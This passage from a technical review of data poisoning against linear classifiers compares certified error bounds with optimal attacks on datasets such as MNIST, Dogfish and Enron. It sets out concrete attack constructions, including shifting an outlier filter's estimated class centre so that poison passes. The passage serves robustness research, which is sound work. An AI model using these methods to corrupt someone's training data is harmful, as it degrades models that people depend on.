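Replacing examples is slightly worse than adding them, because it also removes clean data. We can treat each added example as a replacement for an extra clean one. The training set then has 1.03n examples, of which 2.9% are poisoned, and the term falls from 0.12DR to 0.117DR. The comparison with the experiments is still rough, because the theorem covers a single pass of SGD and an attacker who can't see later examples, while in the experiments the attackers see all the data and the victim trains to the minimum.

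### Why some datasets resist

Suya and colleagues first work out the optimal attack for inputs that are single numbers. Suppose that inputs in the negative class are normally distributed around −2 and those in the positive class around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The attacker may add inputs between −u and u. The classifier, trained on the hinge loss, predicts the sign of wx + b, where w is either 1 or −1. The best attack adds points only at −u, labelled positive, and at u, labelled negative.

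This attack can shift the boundary or reverse the classifier. The hinge loss has the same slope however far a misclassified example lies from the boundary, so 3% poison contributes at most 0.03 to the gradient with respect to the offset b. The boundary moves until the clean examples near it cancel that contribution. Here it moves by only 0.12, and the error rate rises from 2.28% to 2.36%.

To reverse the classifier, the attacker must make the total loss at w = 1 higher than at w = −1. Reversing w raises the average clean loss by 2.92 but removes the poison's loss of 0.03(1 + u). The reversal therefore lowers the total loss only if u is at least about 96, and the error rate then jumps to 97.7%. With the class means at −1 and 1, a range of about 53 is enough. With the means at −2 and 2 but a standard deviation of 2, the attacker needs a range of about 88. The reversal is therefore harder when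 the classes are well separated, their spread is small and the permitted range is small.

In a real linear model the weights can take any value, and the optimal attack is unknown. Suya and colleagues instead prove an upper bound. For the hinge loss, it is

error rate after poisoning ≤ clean loss + ε(1 + width),

where the width is the range of scores that the clean model's weights give to permitted inputs. The poisoned model has the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, so its total is no higher than the clean model's. The clean model, in turn, has a loss of at most 1 + width on any permitted example. With a clean loss of 0.05 and ε = 3%, the bound is 20% for a width of 4, but it is useless for a width of 100.

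To compare datasets, Suya and colleagues measure the gap between the average scores of the two classes. They divide it by the spread of scores within the classes and by the width of the permitted region. Higher ratios should mean more resistance. These are the results for support vector machines:

| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error with 3% poison | Gap ÷ spread | Gap ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
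| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult (census income) | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without examples near the boundary | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The ratios separate resistant datasets from vulnerable ones much better than the clean error does. But this partly depends on computing them only from test examples that the clean model classifies correctly, as the table does. With all test examples included, Adult's first ratio falls from 9.65 to 1.45, close to Enron's, although Adult's error rises by only 3.2 points under attack. Suya and colleagues justify the restriction by arguing that only correctly classified examples can become new errors. That is reasonable, but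 seven datasets are too few to test whether the restriction makes the ratios more reliable.

### A bound and an attack from one algorithm

The bound above uses the clean model, but the same argument works for any weight vector w, so one can search for the w that gives the lowest bound. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, do this for a defender who first removes outliers and then trains. Define

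U(w) = average clean loss of w + ε × the highest loss of w on any example that passes the filter.

In each round, their algorithm finds the permitted example with the highest loss under the current weights, records U(w), and updates the weights using the clean data and that example. After εn rounds, the examples it found form an attack, and the lowest recorded value of U is the upper bound. For convex losses, the difference between this bound and the total loss the attack causes shrinks towards zero as the number of poisoned examples grows.

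The loss in this guarantee is the training loss on clean and poisoned data together. To turn it into a bound on test error, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that training and test loss are close and that the filter doesn't remove important clean examples. Their algorithm also requires the clean data, so they recommend it for comparing defences at the design stage rather than for certifying a deployed model.

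The experiments used a filter that is given the true centre of each class and removes examples too far from it. With 30% poison, the certified error was 7% on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish, while none of the attacks tried produced an error above 4% on either dataset. Simple label flips and attacks based on gradient descent did less damage than the attack the algorithm generated. On IMDB, a set of reviews with 89,527 distinct words, 3% poison raised the test error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The bounds for text were looser because they allow fractional word counts, whereas a real attack must use whole numbers.

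Suya and colleagues obtained approximate error bounds of 20.1% on MNIST 1–7 and 34.9% on Dogfish with 3% poison and no filter. The best attacks produced errors of 3.6% and 8.7%.

### Filters trained on poisoned data

A real defender doesn't know the true class centres and has to estimate them from data that may contain poison. When Steinhardt and colleagues estimated the centres from poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on MNIST 1–7 to 40%, far above the 7% bound for the filter with the true centres. On Dogfish the error reached 22%. The 7% bound holds only if the attacker can't influence the filter.

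A one-dimensional example shows how the attacker can get round the filter. Suppose every clean positive example is at 1, and the filter removes positive examples more than 1.5 from the centre of their class. If the filter uses the true centre, the attacker can place poison no lower than −0.5. If it uses the average of all positive examples, including the poison, the attacker can move the centre. Suppose half the clean data are positive and the attacker adds positive poison equal to 30% of the clean data, or 0.6 poison examples for every clean positive one. Placing all the poison at −1.4 moves the average to 0.1, so the poison is exactly 1.5 away and passes. With 3% poison, the lowest position that passes is −0.59, which is hardly better for the attacker than −0.5.

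The real attack also rotates one of the filter's boundaries, but it too needs a lot of poisoned data. Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify that both image datasets were resistant at poisoning levels of up to 5%.

A filter that data can influence may still help. Suya and colleagues report that a filter of the same kind reduced the rise in error from 31.9 to 25.6 points on Enron and, with 10% poison, from 7.7 to 1.0 points on MNIST 1–7. On Enron the filter increased the ratio of gap to width from 0.01 to 0.11, close to MNIST 4–9's, yet the attack still did nearly four times as much damage on Enron as on MNIST 4–9. A small permitted region evidently can't make up for classes that overlap as much as Enron's.

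### How many examples a given model requires

One can also choose a bad target model and ask how much poison is needed to produce it. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives both an attack and a lower bound. The attack repeatedly trains a model on the current data and adds the example whose loss under that model most exceeds its loss under the target. For convex losses with suitable regularisation, the trained model approaches any target that some training set could produce.

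The lower bound compares the target with any other model w. Without the penalty terms, the number of poisoned examples must be at least

(clean loss of the target − clean loss of w) / (the most by which one permitted example can favour the target over w),

where the clean losses are totals over the training set. With fewer examples, w would still have the lower total loss, so training would not choose the target. If the target's clean loss is 200 higher and no example can favour it by more than 4, the attacker needs at least 50 examples. The attack tries many intermediate models for w and keeps the highest bound.

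| Dataset and aim | Clean training examples | Poisoned examples used | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, misclassify one group of low earners | 15,682 | 1,866 | 1,667 |
| MNIST 1–7, about 5% error | 13,007 | 1,737 | 874 |
| MNIST 1–7, about 10% error | 13,007 | 5,458 | 3,850 |
| Dogfish, about 10% error | 1,800 | 32 | 15 |
| Dogfish, about 30% error | 1,800 | 169 | 83 |

On Adult, the attack uses at most 12% more examples than the minimum needed to produce the same model. On Dogfish, it may use about twice as many as necessary.

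Each of these lower bounds applies to one particular target model, and other models with the same error rate may require fewer poisoned examples. In the 2023 experiments, adding 10% poison to MNIST 1–7, or about 1,300 examples, raised the error to about 9%, whereas one target model with about 10% error requires 3,850. The choice of target can therefore matter more than how efficiently the attacker reaches it, though differences in the training settings may also contribute to the gap.

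### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, let the attacker choose the inputs of the added examples, while the labels alternate between the two classes. The attacker aims to maximise the logistic loss on the clean training data. A standard solver, started from five random points, looks for a good attack but can't prove that it has found the best one. The table shows the average loss of test accuracy for five of their eight datasets:

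| Dataset | 5% poison | 20% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 points | 9.9 points |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 2.7 points | 9.9 points |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 points | 28.7 points |
| College (university type) | 14.4 points | 18.5 points |
| Spambase (spam) | 26.0 points | 26.7 points |

On all datasets except Spambase, finding the attack took less than a second on average. The differences between datasets are again large. The paper doesn't compare its attack with the earlier ones, so the results don't show that it is stronger.

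Moreira Costa and colleagues also try to bound what the best attack could achieve. They rewrite the problem so that the only difficult constraints involve products of two variables, and derive limits on both variables in each product. Within an hour, the new version gave much tighter upper bounds than the standard one, but they stress that proving an attack optimal remains difficult. In *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025), too, commercial solvers found the true optimum only with one poisoned example and at most two features of each type. The exact certificates of Sosnin and colleagues are likewise limited to small problems.

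### Where the gap comes from

A general theorem uses worst-case constants, which assume the largest possible input, weight vector and gradient change for every poisoned example. Computing a bound on the actual dataset shows how much these assumptions loosen the result. For MNIST 1–7 with 3% poison, this replaces a term of 5.7 with a bound of 20.1%, leaving a gap of 16.5 points between the bound and the best attack. For wide networks, the constants are too large for a useful comparison with attacks on real images.

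**Loss and error rate.** A model's loss can be close to its bound while the error rate is far below it, so evaluations should measure both on the poisoned model. On Spambase, for example, the trained model's average loss over clean and poisoned examples can't exceed 0.693, the loss with all weights at zero. With 1,380 clean and 69 poisoned examples, the total loss is therefore at most 1,004. The attack of Moreira Costa and colleagues reached about 908 on the clean examples alone, so the bound on the loss is at most 11% too high. But it doesn't limit the error rate, because it allows an average loss of 0.728 per clean example, and a model that misclassifies every example can have an average loss of 0.693. When the poison increased from 5% to 20%, the loss rose further, to about 998, while accuracy hardly changed.

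**Attacks that fall short of optimal.** The best attack with a larger budget should do at least as much damage as the best attack with a smaller one. Suya and colleagues prove this for an attacker who may add any example that could occur in the clean data. The attacker can fill the extra budget with a mixture of clean examples and existing poison, in the same proportions as the training data, which leaves the trained model unchanged. So if an attack does less damage when its budget grows, it isn't optimal. Several of the four attacks fail this test on Enron. An attack that passes may still be far from optimal, and an exact solver can check how far on a small subset of the data.

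**Favourable data.** If a dataset resists because of its geometry, changing the geometry should make the same attacks more harmful. Suya and colleagues widened the range of values that poisoned MNIST 1–7 images may take, without changing the clean data. The rise in error grew from 2.4 points with the normal range of 0 to 1, to 7.8 points with 0 to 5 and 15.6 with 0 to 10. (Pixel values above 1 don't correspond to real images, so this is only a test of the explanation.)

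A second experiment replaced examples far from the boundary with copies of examples close to it. The rise in error grew to 8.1 points, and the ratio of gap to width fell to 0.12. Widening the range from 1 to 2 had also reduced the ratio to 0.12, but in that case the error rose by only 3.6 points. The other 4.5 points therefore probably come from having more examples near the boundary.

A bound may cover a stronger attacker than the experiment uses, or a different one. Rerunning the attack under exactly the rules that the bound assumes removes this mismatch. With a frozen feature extractor, for example, this requires converting a limit on pixel changes into a limit on feature changes.

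On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy can be far lower than the accuracy measured under attack. When models trained on 500 separate blocks of the data vote on each test image, the certified accuracy falls to zero at 0.5% poison. The best indiscriminate attacks that Suya and colleagues cite lowered a network's accuracy only from 95% to 81% with 3% poison. The two figures concern different learners, since the attacked network trained on all the data. The certificate also allows different poison for each test image, while an indiscriminate attacker must use the same poison for all of them.

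A mismatch can also make an attack look stronger than it is. The attackers in the 3% benchmark could see the test data. On Dogfish, which has few examples and many features, their poison raised the error to 31.8% on the test set but to only 6.5% on the clean training set. Measuring the error on examples the attacker has never seen would show how much of the damage carries over to new data.
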